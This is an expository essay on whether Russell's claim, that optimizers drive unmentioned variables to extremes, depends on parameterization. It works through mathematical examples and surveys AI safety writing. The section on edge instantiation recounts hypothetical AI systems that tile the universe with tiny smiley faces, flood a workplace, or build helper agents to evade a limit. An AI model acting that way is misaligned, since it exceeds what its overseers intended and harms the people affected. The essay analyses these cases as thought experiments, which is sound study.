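# Why whether a variable counts as extreme depends on how the problem is parameterized

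## Russell's claim and what it means to parameterize a problem

An optimizer is any procedure that searches possible choices for the one that scores best by some stated measure. A route planner looking for the shortest drive is an optimizer, and so is a program that adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors. In 2014 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading textbook on artificial intelligence, warned that when the measure leaves out some of the quantities that describe a situation, an optimizer will often push those quantities to extremes. People who worry about advanced AI have repeated the claim since.

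Russell's claim is about variables, and we can usually describe the same situation with many different sets of variables. A variable at its limit in one description may not correspond to any variable at its limit in another. So part of Russell's claim may be about the world, and part may only reflect the choice of description.

### The sentence and its setting

In November 2014, Edge.org published *The Myth Of AI*, a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014). Lanier argued that the mythology around AI does more harm than the algorithms, and that fear of machines taking over distracts people from harder political questions. Edge invited replies, and Russell sent one.

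Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, was concerned with machines that make very good decisions, rather than machines that wake up and turn evil. A decision is "good" in this sense if it scores highly on a function a human designer specified. That function may not match what people value, because human values are hard to pin down. Suppose a system optimizes over n variables, but its objective depends on only k of them (k < n). Russell wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution very bad. He compared this to the old stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which someone gets exactly what he asked for.

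Writers on AI safety soon began to quote the sentence routinely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a similar theorem for a fixed list of attributes. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, are still working on the wider question of how bad the results can be when a powerful optimizer is given a slightly wrong statement of human values. In a later essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell argued that because objectives are hard to specify completely and correctly, engineers should build machines that are uncertain about the true objective.

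Some readers wanted to know where Russell's claim came from. One of them doubts, in the forum post *AGI is likely to be cautious*, that it holds for agents in an uncertain world. This reader was told that the claim was straightforward optimization theory, then searched online and looked through Stephen Boyd's *Convex Optimization*, a standard text, but did not find it there. Optimization theory does at least supply the vocabulary for the claim.

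### Objectives, constraints and variables

An optimization problem has an objective and a feasible set. The objective is a function that assigns a number to each choice, such as the cost of a plan or the length of a route. The feasible set contains all the choices that satisfy the constraints, such as a budget, a speed limit or a law of physics. An optimum is a feasible choice that no other feasible choice beats. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives these definitions for minimizing a cost. Maximizing an objective is equivalent to minimizing its negative.

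A problem can have several optima or none. For example, there is no largest number strictly below 1. *Mathematical Analysis Volume II* (2023) states the usual guarantee that a continuous objective attains both a largest and a smallest value on a feasible set that is bounded and includes its own edge. The best choice may lie inside the set or on its edge, so the textbook method finds the inside points where the objective is momentarily flat, finds the best point on the edge, and compares them.

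Mathematicians call the largest and smallest values of the objective its "extreme values", but Russell used the phrase for values of the variables. Every maximum is by definition an extreme value of the objective, whatever values the variables take.

Russell evidently used "unconstrained" loosely, to mean the variables on which the objective does not depend. In the robotics text, a problem is unconstrained when every list of n real numbers is a permitted choice. A variable in such a problem has no largest or smallest value, so no optimizer could set it to one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the variables Russell had in mind "unmentioned", which is clearer. In their running example, the designers of a recommender system care about four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. The true utility, which measures how good a state really is, adds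 up all four. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers write only ad revenue and engagement quality into the objective. The system therefore optimizes a proxy that leaves diversity and well-being unmentioned.

All of this assumes that we already have a list of variables. A variable is a function that assigns a number to each state of the world, as temperature does, and the states do not come with a preferred set of variables. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction that has two trains and two switches. The junction has four possible states: both trains go straight, only train 1 turns, only train 2 turns, or both turn and crash. A signalman could identify the state by asking whether train 1 turns and whether train 2 turns, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no. He could equally well ask whether train 1 turns and whether the two trains do the same thing. Either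 pair of answers picks out exactly one of the four states.

Each pair of questions is a parameterization, a set of variables that together identify every state. Replacing one such set with another is a reparameterization. The crash is the state (1, 1) in both of the signalman's systems, but "only train 2 turns" is (0, 1) in the first and (0, 0) in the second, even though the trains do the same thing in either case. Students learn a similar change of variables in school when they describe a point on a plane first by x and y, then by its distance from the origin and an angle.

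### One throw in two descriptions

Suppose someone throws a ball from ground level over flat ground, with no air resistance. The thrower can choose any speed up to 10 metres per second and any angle from 0° (along the ground) to 90° (straight up), and wants the ball to land as far away as possible. If the speed is v, the angle is θ, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared, the ball lands at a distance of

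R = v² sin(2θ) / g.

At any angle in between, a faster throw goes farther, so the best speed is the full 10 m/s. The sine is largest, at 1, when 2θ is 90°, so the best angle is 45°. This throw lands 100/9.81, or about 10.2 metres, away. In this description, the speed is at its maximum and the angle is exactly in the middle of its range.

A physics teacher might prefer to describe the throw by its horizontal speed u and its vertical speed w. The two descriptions carry the same information, since u = v cos θ and w = v sin θ, and anyone who knows u and w can recover the speed by Pythagoras and the angle from the ratio w/u. (A ball thrown at zero speed has no definite angle, but nobody trying for distance will choose that throw.) The ball stays in the air for 2w/g seconds and covers u metres of ground in each of them, so the objective becomes

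R = 2uw / g,

and the speed limit becomes u² + w² ≤ 100. Each of the two speeds can be anything from 0 to 10, though they cannot both be 10 at once. Because (u − w)² is never negative, 2uw can be at most u² + w², and hence at most 100. It reaches 100 only when u and w are equal and the thrower uses the whole speed limit, which makes each of them the square root of 50, about 7.07. The ball again lands 10.2 metres away. This time neither variable is at its largest or smallest value.

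The thrower specified distance but not height. The ball's peak height is w²/(2g), which is about 2.55 metres for the best throw. A full-speed throw straight up would reach 5.10 metres, so height, the unspecified variable, ends up at half its possible maximum.

| Variable | Value at the best throw | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Angle | 45° | 0° to 90° |
| Horizontal speed | 7.07 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
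| Vertical speed | 7.07 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Peak height | 2.55 m | 0 to 5.10 m |

All five rows describe the same throw. The arm's motion and the ball's path are the same whether we record a speed and an angle or two speeds, but the shape of the feasible set changes. It is a rectangle when the axes are speed and angle, and a quarter disc when they are horizontal and vertical speed. The best throw is at the midpoint of one side of the rectangle, and halfway along the arc of the quarter disc.

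The example depends on the thrower wanting as much distance as possible. The forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* raises the doubt that Russell's claim, though plausible when a system maximizes something, might fail when a variable only has to reach some ordinary value, but it goes on to argue that the danger comes back in an uncertain world. If the thrower only wants the ball to land 5 metres away, full-speed throws at 14.7° and 75.3° both work, and so does a throw of 7.0 m/s at 45°, which puts neither speed nor angle at a limit. These throws peak at about 0.33, 4.77 and 1.25 metres, and the aim gives the thrower no reason to prefer any of them.

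The longest throw does not count against Russell's claim in either of the two descriptions so far, because the objective in each depends on both variables. His claim is about objectives that depend on fewer variables than the description contains. But any throw that leaves the ground can also be described by the distance it covers and the peak height it reaches. The objective is then distance alone, so Russell's claim applies, yet the longest throw has a peak height of 2.55 metres, in the middle of the range for that variable.

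We could also describe the throws by their horizontal speed u and peak height h. The distance is then u√(8h/g), which depends on both u and h. The formula now includes peak height, even though the thrower's aim, the feasible throws and the best throw have not changed.

Russell wrote "often", and one ball cannot refute a claim about what often happens. To count how often the unmentioned variables go to extremes, one must first choose which variables to count, and there is no limit to the lists one could write for the thrower's problem. The meaning of "extreme" is also unsettled. In the table it means the largest or smallest possible value, while the post on variance minimisation uses it to mean unusual. The doubter who searched Boyd's textbook complained that the phrase about extreme values "isn't very well defined".

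Russell's claim treats the variables and their extreme values as part of the problem. But the thrower's problem includes only a set of possible throws and a way of ranking them by distance. Is the best throw extreme regardless of which variables describe it?

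## What "extreme", "boundary" and "corner" mean, and which changes of variables preserve them

Whether a variable counts as extreme depends on what "extreme" means, and people use the word in at least five ways. Suppose a heating system can hold an office at any temperature from 10 °C to 40 °C, and its controller picks 40 °C. This choice is extreme in all five ways. It is at the end of the feasible range. It is a large number for an office temperature. It is unusual, since hardly any offices are that hot. It does not lie between two other feasible temperatures. It is also very unpleasant for the people who work there.

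All five descriptions are true of 40 °C, so it hardly matters here which one a speaker means. If we change the scale or add a second variable, some of them can be true while others are false.

### The ends of a range

A runner can keep up any speed from 6 to 15 kilometres per hour. Her pace, the number of minutes she takes to run each kilometre, goes from 10 at her slowest to 4 at her fastest. Switching from speed to pace swaps the maximum and the minimum, since her highest speed is her lowest pace, but every speed between the two extremes still corresponds to a pace between the two extremes.

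This holds for every change of scale that is continuous (it has no jumps) and invertible (different old values get different new values, so we can recover the old value from the new one). Such a change f must either rise throughout the interval or fall throughout it. If f did neither, there would be three values a < b < c such that f(b) is higher than both f(a) and f(c), or lower than both. If f(b) is higher, pick a level below f(b) but above the other two. Because f has no jumps, it passes through that level between a and b, and again between b and c. Two old values then share one new value, which contradicts the assumption that f is invertible. If f(b) is lower, the same argument works with a level above f(b) but below the other two.

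The argument needs both conditions. Without continuity, we could swap only the labels of 10 °C and 25 °C. This loses no information, but the coldest feasible temperature now has a label from the middle of the range. But when a situation has only a few separate states, like the railway junction with its two trains, no state is "next to" another, so continuity doesn't rule out any relabeling.

A change of variables can look like a simple rescaling and still not be invertible. Suppose an office manager records how far the temperature is from 20 °C, |T − 20|. Both 18 °C and 22 °C give a distance of 2, so the temperature can't be recovered from the distance. The distance is a new variable, with its own range from 0 to 20. At 20 °C, the temperature is well inside its range while the distance is at its minimum. At 10 °C, the temperature is at its minimum while the distance is 10, halfway along its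 range. (If the system could only produce temperatures of 20 °C and above, the distance would just be T − 20, an ordinary rescaling.) Any state can be put at the minimum of some variable in this way, since we can always define a variable that measures the distance from that state.

If we replace each variable by an increasing or decreasing function of that variable alone, any variable at an end of its range stays at an end. This may not hold if the new variables combine the old ones. Suppose a red die shows 6 and a blue die shows 3. We could instead give their sum, 9, and their difference (red minus blue), 3, which together determine both dice. Red is at its maximum, but sums range from 2 to 12 and differences from −5 to 5, so neither new variable is at an end of its range.

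### Large numbers

If a horse wins x races for every one it loses, the odds that it wins are x to 1 and the probability is x/(1 + x). Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.99, and odds of 999,999 to 1 correspond to 0.999999. From the first case to the second, the odds grow about ten-thousandfold, while the probability rises by less than 0.01.

Odds and probability rank horses in the same order. Among horses that sometimes lose, neither has a largest value, but odds increase without limit while probability only approaches 1. So the ends of the two scales correspond, even though the sizes of the numbers differ. When someone warns that an optimizer will drive a variable "to infinity", part of the warning may be about the scale. Even an ordinary change of units can affect size, because it may move the zero. For example, water freezes at 0 on the Celsius scale and about 273 on the Kelvin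 scale.

### Unusual values

To call a value unusual, we need a reference distribution, which gives the probability of finding the variable in any part of its range. For the office, it might come from the temperatures of other offices. Even after we choose a distribution, there are two common ways to decide which values are unusual, and only one of them always gives the same answer after a change of scale.

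The safe way to define "extreme" is by percentiles, which statisticians generalize as quantiles. The 90th percentile is the value that 90% of cases do not exceed. *Quantile methods*, a set of class notes by Arellano (2009), proves that if g never decreases, the quantile of g(Y) is g applied to the quantile of Y. The cases in which Y is at or below some value q are also cases in which g(Y) is at or below g(q), so the count is the same. One example in the notes is a variable that takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally often. Its median is 3. Squaring the values gives 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, and the median becomes 9, which is 3 squared. The average, however, goes from 3 to 11 rather than 9.

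*Quantile regression 40 years on* (Koenker, 2017) uses the same rule for monotone changes. When the change is decreasing, we count from the other end, so a runner at the 90th percentile for speed is at the 10th for pace. Either way, a value in the top or bottom 1% of a distribution stays in the top or bottom 1%. Changes that mix variables may not preserve this. For example, when rolling two dice, a double six has the rarest possible sum but the most common difference.

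The other way is to use probability density. If a variable can take any value in a range, the chance of hitting one exact value is usually zero, so people look at the probability per unit of the variable and call a value unusual where this density is low. But "per unit" depends on the units. If z = f(x), the density at the new value is

p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|,

where f′ is the slope of f. As Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, explain, density goes up where the change squeezes points together and down where it spreads them apart.

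*Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (Cerquides, 2021) gives the example of an analyst who is unsure of a coin's chance of landing heads, θ, and expresses this uncertainty by the density 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))). The density is lowest at θ = 0.5 and rises without bound near θ = 0 and θ = 1, so the analyst seems to expect a badly biased coin. If we describe the coin by arcsin θ instead, the density peaks only at the coin that always lands tails, and if we describe it by 1/θ, only at the coin that always lands heads.

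The analyst's opinion is the same in all three cases. For example, the probability that θ is at most 0.1 is about 20% whichever variable we use, and the median is always a fair coin. So in terms of θ, a fair coin is the most unusual coin if we judge by density, even though it is at the 50th percentile.

Cerquides solves this by measuring how far apart two coins are with the Fisher metric, a standard distance between probability distributions that does not depend on how we label them. The analyst's density is flat with respect to this metric. This works, but only because we have added a way of measuring distance to the problem.

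Le Lan and Dinh studied programs that flag unusual data, for instance in medicine or self-driving cars. They proved that a change of variables can alter density almost arbitrarily. Suppose a distribution has positive density everywhere on a convex set, and each point is assigned a new density value. If these values vary continuously and stay above some positive number, some continuous invertible change of variables gives every point exactly its assigned density. With two or more variables, a change of variables can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an unusual one without altering the overall distribution.

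One of their demonstrations uses a generated image that is nearly all black, with a few white pixels and a few of one particular dark grey. Most people would pick out the white pixels as odd. A program that scores pixels by their probability density would flag only the grey ones, even if its density estimates were perfect.

Statisticians run into the same problem when they estimate a quantity by the peak of its density, because the location of the peak depends on the parameterization. *Invariant Bayesian estimation on manifolds* (2005) describes criticism of this dependence as "frequent and well-founded", and *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) shows that a suitable reparameterization can put the estimate at any value, whatever the data. A change of variables does preserve the probability of a whole region. It also preserves the ratio of two densities at the same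 point, because it divides both by the same slope, which cancels. To use either quantity, someone still has to choose the region or the second density.

### Strange or bad in human eyes

People who worry about extreme solutions usually care most about whether humans would find the result bizarre or terrible. In *Edge instantiation*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) named the suspicion that optimizers tend to produce such results. He hypothesized that for most goals we might try to give a powerful AI system, the highest-scoring outcome lies at an edge of the space of solutions, and that this edge is a "weird extreme" from our point of view.

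Yudkowsky's first example responds to a proposal by Bill Hibbard to give AI systems the goal of making humans smile, which they would learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently capable system would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. If the goal is to make as many smiling faces as possible, each face should be as small as possible, because halving the diameter yields eight times as many faces from the same amount of material. The objective leaves the size of a face free, and that size goes to its minimum. Yudkowsky explicitly connects this with Russell's observation about such free variables.

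The smiley faces are extreme in several of our senses. Their diameter is at one end of its range, and so is the number of faces per gram, if we record that instead. The diameter is a tiny number in metres, though not in nanometres. Their size is very unusual compared with that of the faces people have seen. The faces are also not what anyone who asked for smiles wanted.

Yudkowsky also considers attempts to patch the goal. In a version of the sorcerer's apprentice, an agent has to fill a cauldron, and its owner has about four buckets of water in mind. If more water always scores higher, the agent floods the workplace. If the owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it stays under the limit by building other agents that flood the workplace. If the score is instead 1 for at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, the agent may still build helpers to fill the cauldron repeatedly,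 because this raises the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. These hypothetical cases make it plausible that a patched goal will have another strange optimum, but they do not show how often that happens.

An outcome can also be at an edge without being strange or bad. Yudkowsky accepts that if human values were simple enough to write down in full, the strategy that scored highest on them would be what people wanted, however extreme it was. His argument therefore depends on the premise that human values are complicated, which is separate from whether an outcome is at an edge.

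How good or bad an outcome is does not depend on the variables we use to describe it. A person's first reaction might, since odds of 999 to 1 sound more dramatic than a probability of 0.999, but someone who fully understands the outcome has no reason to judge it differently after a change of variables. Of the five senses of "extreme", badness is therefore the least affected by such changes. It is also the only one we cannot determine from the feasible set or a reference distribution, because it depends on what people value.

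### The edge of the feasible set

Yudkowsky's phrase "edge of the solution space" seems to describe the feasible set as a whole rather than one variable at a time. A feasible point is interior if all points close enough to it are also feasible, and otherwise it is on the boundary. The boundary of a square is its four sides. A point on the boundary need not have any variable at its largest or smallest value. In the earlier example of the longest throw of the ball, neither the horizontal nor the vertical speed was at its limit.

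Many more changes of variables preserve the boundary than preserve the ends of ranges. If we replace n variables with n new ones through a continuous map that has a continuous inverse, interior points go to interior points and boundary points to boundary points, however the map mixes the variables. NPTEL's *Corollary 41.5 (Invariance of domain)* (2012), from an Indian programme of online university courses, gives the result in this form.

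It follows from a theorem called invariance of domain, which L. E. J. Brouwer proved in the early twentieth century. An open set is one with no boundary points of its own, such as a disc without its rim. According to the theorem, a continuous map from an open set in n dimensions into n dimensions, which never sends two points to the same place, has an image that is also open. The lecture notes by Ananthakrishna, Conway and colleagues, in *Topological Manifolds*, contain a full proof, and the idea is easy to see in the plane:

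1. Draw a small circle around an interior point, so small that the whole disc inside it is feasible.
2. The change of variables turns the circle into a closed loop. The loop may be very wiggly, but it does not cross itself, because no two points land in the same place.
3. Such a loop divides the plane into an inside and an outside.
4. The points that were inside the circle fill the whole of the inside of the loop. The centre therefore still has feasible points all around it.

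Boundary points stay on the boundary by the same argument in reverse. If a change of variables made a boundary point interior, changing back to the old variables would keep it interior, but it was originally on the boundary.

This is a remarkably strong guarantee, but each of its conditions does some work.

Changing the number of variables can change which points are on the boundary. A disc drawn on paper has an interior, but in three-dimensional space every point of it is on the boundary, because a small step off the paper leaves the disc. Suppose three departments must share a budget of exactly £100 million. If we describe each plan by all three amounts, every plan is on the boundary, since giving one department any extra money breaks the total. If we list only the first two amounts and work out the third, the possible plans form a triangle, and a plan of 30, 40 and 30 million is well inside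 it. Saying that the best plan is on the boundary is therefore uninformative when all three amounts are used, because the same is true of every plan.

We can repair this by considering only changes that keep the total fixed. Ananthakrishna and colleagues give a more general definition that uses only the set itself. A point is on the boundary if its surroundings within the set look like half of n-dimensional space rather than the whole of it. By this definition, the boundary of a disc is its rim, whatever space the disc sits in, and the surface of a sphere has no boundary.

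A change of variables that loses information can turn a boundary point into an interior one. If a solid ball is lit from directly above, its shadow on the floor is a disc, and the top of the ball falls on the disc's centre. Casting the shadow keeps each point's east and north coordinates and drops its height. The top of the ball is therefore on the boundary in three variables but as far inside as possible in two. Dropping variables cannot turn an interior point into a boundary point, because if a point of the ball has room to move in every direction, so does its shadow. Any point on the rim of the shadow must therefore come from the ball's surface.

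A change of variables that is continuous in only one direction can fail to preserve a boundary. Compass bearings run from 0° up to just under 360°. Due north has the smallest bearing, 0°, but it is not at the edge of the set of directions, because we can turn slightly left or right from it. The conversion from bearings to directions is continuous, but the conversion back jumps from almost 360° to 0° as we turn past north. Ananthakrishna and colleagues prove that if the feasible set is bounded and includes its own edge, the inverse of a continuous change of variables is also continuous.

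With infinitely many variables, a change of variables can move interior points to the boundary even if it loses no information and is continuous in both directions. For example, take the set of all endless lists of numbers in which each list stays within some bound. No list is on the boundary, because any list can be changed slightly without leaving the set. If we write a zero at the front of every list, every list in the new set is on the boundary, because a tiny change to the leading zero takes it out of the set. This matters for decisions such as a schedule that never ends, which a finite list of numbers can't describe.

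### Corners and extreme points

A continuous change preserves the boundary without preserving its shape. Take the square in which x and y both lie between −1 and 1, and pull each point straight toward the centre by multiplying its coordinates by

max(|x|, |y|) / √(x² + y²),

leaving the centre itself where it is. The sides of the square become a circle of radius 1, so the square becomes a disc. The midpoint of the right-hand side, (1, 0), stays put. The corner (1, 1) goes to about (0.71, 0.71), which is a point on a circle like any other. The change is invertible and continuous in both directions, so a corner is not something that continuous changes preserve.

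This change has a crease along the diagonals of the square, where |x| and |y| switch places as the larger of the two. Without creases, corners do survive. A smooth change has derivatives of every order, and near any point it acts almost exactly like a matrix M, the table of its slopes at that point. Suppose M is invertible. If two sides leave a corner of the square in directions a and b, then after the change they leave it in directions Ma and Mb. For the corner to become a smooth edge, these directions would have to be opposite, so that Ma + cMb = 0 for some positive number c, and therefore M(a + cb) = 0. But a + cb is not zero, and an invertible matrix sends only zero to zero. So the angle at the corner can change, say from 90° to 60°, but it cannot become 180°.

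Geometers classify points by depth, the number of boundary faces that meet at a point. Depth is 0 inside a cube, 1 on a face, 2 along an edge and 3 at a vertex. Joyce defines depth this way in *On manifolds with corners* (2009). A point's depth stays the same under every permitted change of coordinates, that is, every diffeomorphism (a smooth map with a smooth inverse).

*Excision for Spaces of Admissible Skeins* (2024), a topology paper, warns that smooth maps need not preserve depth. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x² − y², 2xy) doubles every angle at the origin, so it turns the quarter-plane where x and y are at least zero into a half-plane. The corner at the origin becomes an ordinary point on a straight edge. The map is smooth, and invertible on the quarter-plane, but all its first derivatives are zero at the origin.

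(A "corner solution", in economics, is an optimum at which some variables sit at their bounds. It need not be at a corner in the geometric sense. With two variables, one of them at its limit puts us on a side.)

The remaining sense of "extreme" concerns straight lines. A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. *LP Formulation and Geometry* defines an extreme point of a convex set as one that we cannot write as a mixture λy + (1 − λ)z of two other points in the set, with λ between 0 and 1. The extreme points of a convex polygon are its vertices, and those of a disc are its whole rim, although a disc has no corners. Extreme points always lie on the boundary, but a boundary point need not be extreme. For example, the midpoint of a square's side is not extreme because it lies halfway between two vertices.

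This definition depends on straightness, so a change of variables that bends straight lines can change which points are extreme. Suppose two heating elements, each with a resistance of 1 ohm, share a supply that can deliver at most 100 watts in total. If we describe each setting by the power each element receives, the feasible settings form a triangle with vertices at (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 100). The setting that gives each element 50 watts is halfway between (100, 0) and (0, 100), so it is not an extreme point.

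We can also describe the same settings by voltage. With a resistance of 1 ohm, the voltage is the square root of the power, so the limit becomes V₁² + V₂² ≤ 100 and the triangle becomes a quarter disc. The equal setting is now at about (7.07, 7.07), on the curved part of the edge, and is an extreme point. If we recorded the squares of the powers instead, the slanted side would bend inward, so the set would no longer be convex and the definition would not apply. Both changes rescale each variable separately and preserve the ends of its range, but they do not preserve extreme points.

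The changes that do always preserve them are the invertible affine ones. An affine change multiplies the variables by a matrix and adds constants. It can rotate, stretch, shear or shift the feasible set, but it never bends it. If f is affine, then

f(λy + (1 − λ)z) = λf(y) + (1 − λ)f(z),

so a point lies between two others after the change exactly when it did so before. Other changes may preserve the extreme points of a particular set. A photograph of a table taken at an angle shows the corners of the table as corners, although perspective is not affine. But if we know only that a change is smooth, we cannot count on it. Affine changes also preserve the peak of a probability density, because they divide the density by the same number everywhere.

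Every invertible affine change is a diffeomorphism, and every diffeomorphism is continuous in both directions. So any property preserved by all changes that are continuous in both directions is also preserved by diffeomorphisms and invertible affine changes. Changes that rescale each variable separately do not fit into this order. Converting speed to pace is such a change but is not affine, while replacing the values of two dice with their sum and difference is affine but mixes the two variables.

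In the table, "yes" means that every change of variables of that kind preserves the property, provided the change keeps the number of variables the same and is continuous in both directions.

| Property | Separate rescaling | Any continuous invertible change | Smooth change with a smooth inverse | Invertible affine change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A variable is at an end of its range | Yes, though maximum and minimum may swap | No | No | No |
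| A variable is large in magnitude | No | No | No | No |
| A variable is in the top or bottom 1% of a reference distribution | Yes, though top and bottom may swap | No | No | No |
| A point has the highest probability density | No | No | No | Yes |
| A point is on the boundary of the feasible set | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A point is at a corner | If the rescaling and its inverse are smooth | No | Yes | Yes |
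| A point is an extreme point of a convex set | No | No | No | Yes |
| The outcome is bad by human standards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

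## How one optimum can be extreme in some variables and ordinary in others

A farmer has 10 hectares of land. She can plant x hectares of wheat and y hectares of potatoes, where x and y are at least zero and x + y ≤ 10. She wants as much wheat as possible, so the best plan is x = 10 and y = 0. Her objective doesn't depend on y, and y ends up at its minimum, as Russell would expect.

Suppose a hectare of wheat needs 1 unit of water and 1 unit of fertilizer over the season, while a hectare of potatoes needs 2 units of water and 3 units of fertilizer. The farm's supplier never sees the fields and knows only the two totals:

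s = x + 2y (water)

t = x + 3y (fertilizer)

The supplier can still work out what the farmer planted, because y = t − s and x = 3s − 2t. For example, a farmer who used 14 units of water and 18 of fertilizer planted 6 hectares of wheat and 4 of potatoes. So s and t describe the same plans as x and y.

Water use can range from 0, if the farmer plants nothing, to 20, if she plants only potatoes. Fertilizer use can range from 0 to 30. The best plan plants wheat on every hectare and uses 10 units each of water and fertilizer. Water is in the middle of its range and fertilizer is a third of the way up, so neither is extreme, although the area of wheat is at its maximum.

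Plotted with x and y as axes, the possible plans form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). With s and t as axes, they form a slanted triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 10) and (20, 30). The best plan is at a corner of both triangles because this change of variables preserves boundaries and corners. But in the slanted triangle, s and t are both smallest at (0, 0) and largest at (20, 30), so the best plan, at (10, 10), has an intermediate value of each.

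The example works because potatoes need more water and fertilizer than wheat. If wheat needed 2 units of water per hectare and potatoes only 1, the best plan would use 20 units, the maximum possible.

### Which variables the objective mentions

In terms of water and fertilizer, the farmer's objective is 3s − 2t. It depends on both variables, so Russell's claim about variables the objective omits no longer applies to either. Yet the farmer still wants wheat and doesn't care about potatoes.

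An objective does not depend on a variable if changing that variable while holding the others fixed never changes the score. Equivalently, the partial derivative with respect to that variable is zero everywhere. Whether this is true depends on which other variables are held fixed.

If we describe a plan by its areas of wheat, x, and potatoes, y, the objective is x, and adding potatoes while wheat stays fixed doesn't change it. If we describe the plan by the total planted area, L = x + y, and potatoes, the objective is L − y. Adding a hectare of potatoes while the total stays fixed then removes a hectare of wheat, which lowers the objective by one hectare. The variable y is the potato area in both descriptions, but it appears in the objective only in the second.

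If we keep one variable and replace the other with the sum of the two, the derivative with respect to the variable we kept changes, and the derivative with respect to the new variable equals the one with respect to the variable it replaced. On the farm, the derivative for potatoes goes from 0 to −1, while the derivative for planted area is 1, as it was for wheat. Students often expect the derivative with respect to the variable we kept to stay the same. The forum post *The second fundamental confusion of calculus* discusses a change of this type from Roger Penrose's *The Road to Reality*.

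Calculus Subwiki's *Meaning of partial derivative depends on entire coordinate system* gives an economic example in which a country's military spending depends on its GDP per head and its population. Suppose the country always spends 2% of its total GDP on the military. If population stays fixed, a higher GDP per head means more military spending. If total GDP stays fixed, a higher GDP per head means fewer people share the same income, so military spending doesn't change. A formula for military spending therefore includes GDP per head when the other variable is population, but not when it is total GDP.

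The difference can be physical as well as notational. *Experts' understanding of partial derivatives using the Partial Derivative Machine* (2014) describes mathematicians experimenting with a mechanical device that has two sides, each with a position and a force. Adding force to one side moved it less when they held the other side's position fixed than when they held the other side's force fixed.

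Being unmentioned and being extreme can occur in any combination. The farm provides all four:

| Variables | Objective | Unmentioned variable | Values at the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, potatoes | x | Potatoes | Wheat at its maximum, potatoes at their minimum |
| Wheat, water | x | Water | Wheat at its maximum, water in the middle |
| Planted area, potatoes | L − y | None | Area at its maximum, potatoes at their minimum |
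| Water, fertilizer | 3s − 2t | None | Water in the middle, fertilizer a third of the way up |

When we describe the problem in terms of wheat and water, the variable we leave out is in the middle of its range at the optimum, just as peak height was for the ball's longest throw.

We can even choose where in its range the variable left out of the objective ends up. If we pair wheat with the variable y + cx, for any number c, the objective still depends on wheat alone. At the best plan, this new variable equals 10c. When c is between 0 and 1, the variable ranges from 0 to 10, so it ends up a fraction c of the way along. Setting c = 0 gives potatoes, and c = 1/2 gives half the water use.

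### The normal cone

There is a general test for whether a linear variable is extreme at a given point. A linear variable is a weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ of the original n variables. The list of weights w is the variable's direction, and the variable increases fastest when the point moves in that direction.

Suppose the feasible set C is convex and has an interior, and let p be one of its points. The normal cone at p, as Weisstein, in *Normal Cone*, defines it, is the set of all directions v such that

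v · (q − p) ≤ 0 for every q in C.

This inequality means that the weighted sum v · q is never larger than v · p, so the variable with direction v is largest at p. A linear variable is therefore at its maximum at p exactly when its direction is in the normal cone, and at its minimum exactly when the opposite direction is in the cone.

Optimization theorists use the same condition to recognize an optimum. *Average-case thresholds for exact regularization of linear programs* (Friedlander, Kubal and colleagues, 2025) states that a point is optimal for a linear objective exactly when the objective's direction is in the normal cone at that point. So a variable is extreme at the farmer's best plan if someone who wanted only to maximize or only to minimize it could have chosen the same plan.

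At a corner of a polygon, the normal cone consists of all the directions between the outward perpendiculars of the two sides that meet there. The best plan for the farm is at the corner where y = 0 meets x + y = 10. The outward perpendiculars there are (0, −1) and (1, 1), so the cone consists of the directions whose weights (a, b) satisfy a ≥ 0 and b ≤ a. Wheat's direction, (1, 0), is in the cone, so wheat is at its maximum. Potatoes' direction, (0, 1), is not in the cone, but its opposite, (0, −1), is, so potatoes are at their minimum. For water, (1, 2), and fertilizer, (1, 3), neither the direction nor its opposite is in the cone, so neither variable is at its maximum or minimum.

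This normal cone covers 135° out of 360°. The cone and the directions opposite it make up three-quarters of all directions, so a linear variable chosen at random would probably be extreme at the farmer's best plan. Water and fertilizer are in the remaining quarter, which contains the variables that give both crops weights of the same sign and give potatoes the larger weight.

Even this fraction depends on the units, because choosing a random direction requires a scale for each variable, just as probability density did. If we measured potatoes in tenths of a hectare and again chose a direction at random, the chance would fall from 75% to about 53%.

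### Some set of variables always avoids the extremes

For any boundary point in two or more dimensions, we can find a full set of linear variables, none of which is extreme at that point.

1. The normal cone at p never contains both a nonzero direction v and its opposite. If it did, the variable v · q would be at its maximum and its minimum at p, so it would have the same value everywhere in C. The set would then be flat and have no interior. *Operator systems and convex sets with many normal cones* (2016) makes the same assumption, that the set has interior points, for this reason.
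2. Take any nonzero direction v in the normal cone and rotate it gradually until it points the opposite way. It starts in the normal cone and ends in the opposite cone. The two cones share no nonzero direction, and each includes its own edges, so the arrow cannot pass from one straight into the other. There must be a gap between them, and any direction in the gap belongs to a variable that is not extreme at p.
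3. If a direction is in the gap, so is every direction close enough to it. By tilting it slightly in different ways, we can get n directions, none of which is a combination of the others. These give n variables that together identify every state, and none of them is extreme at p.

On the farm, the direction of planted area is at 45° and the direction of potatoes is at 90°. As we rotate from the first to the second, we pass the directions of water, at about 63°, and fertilizer, at about 72°.

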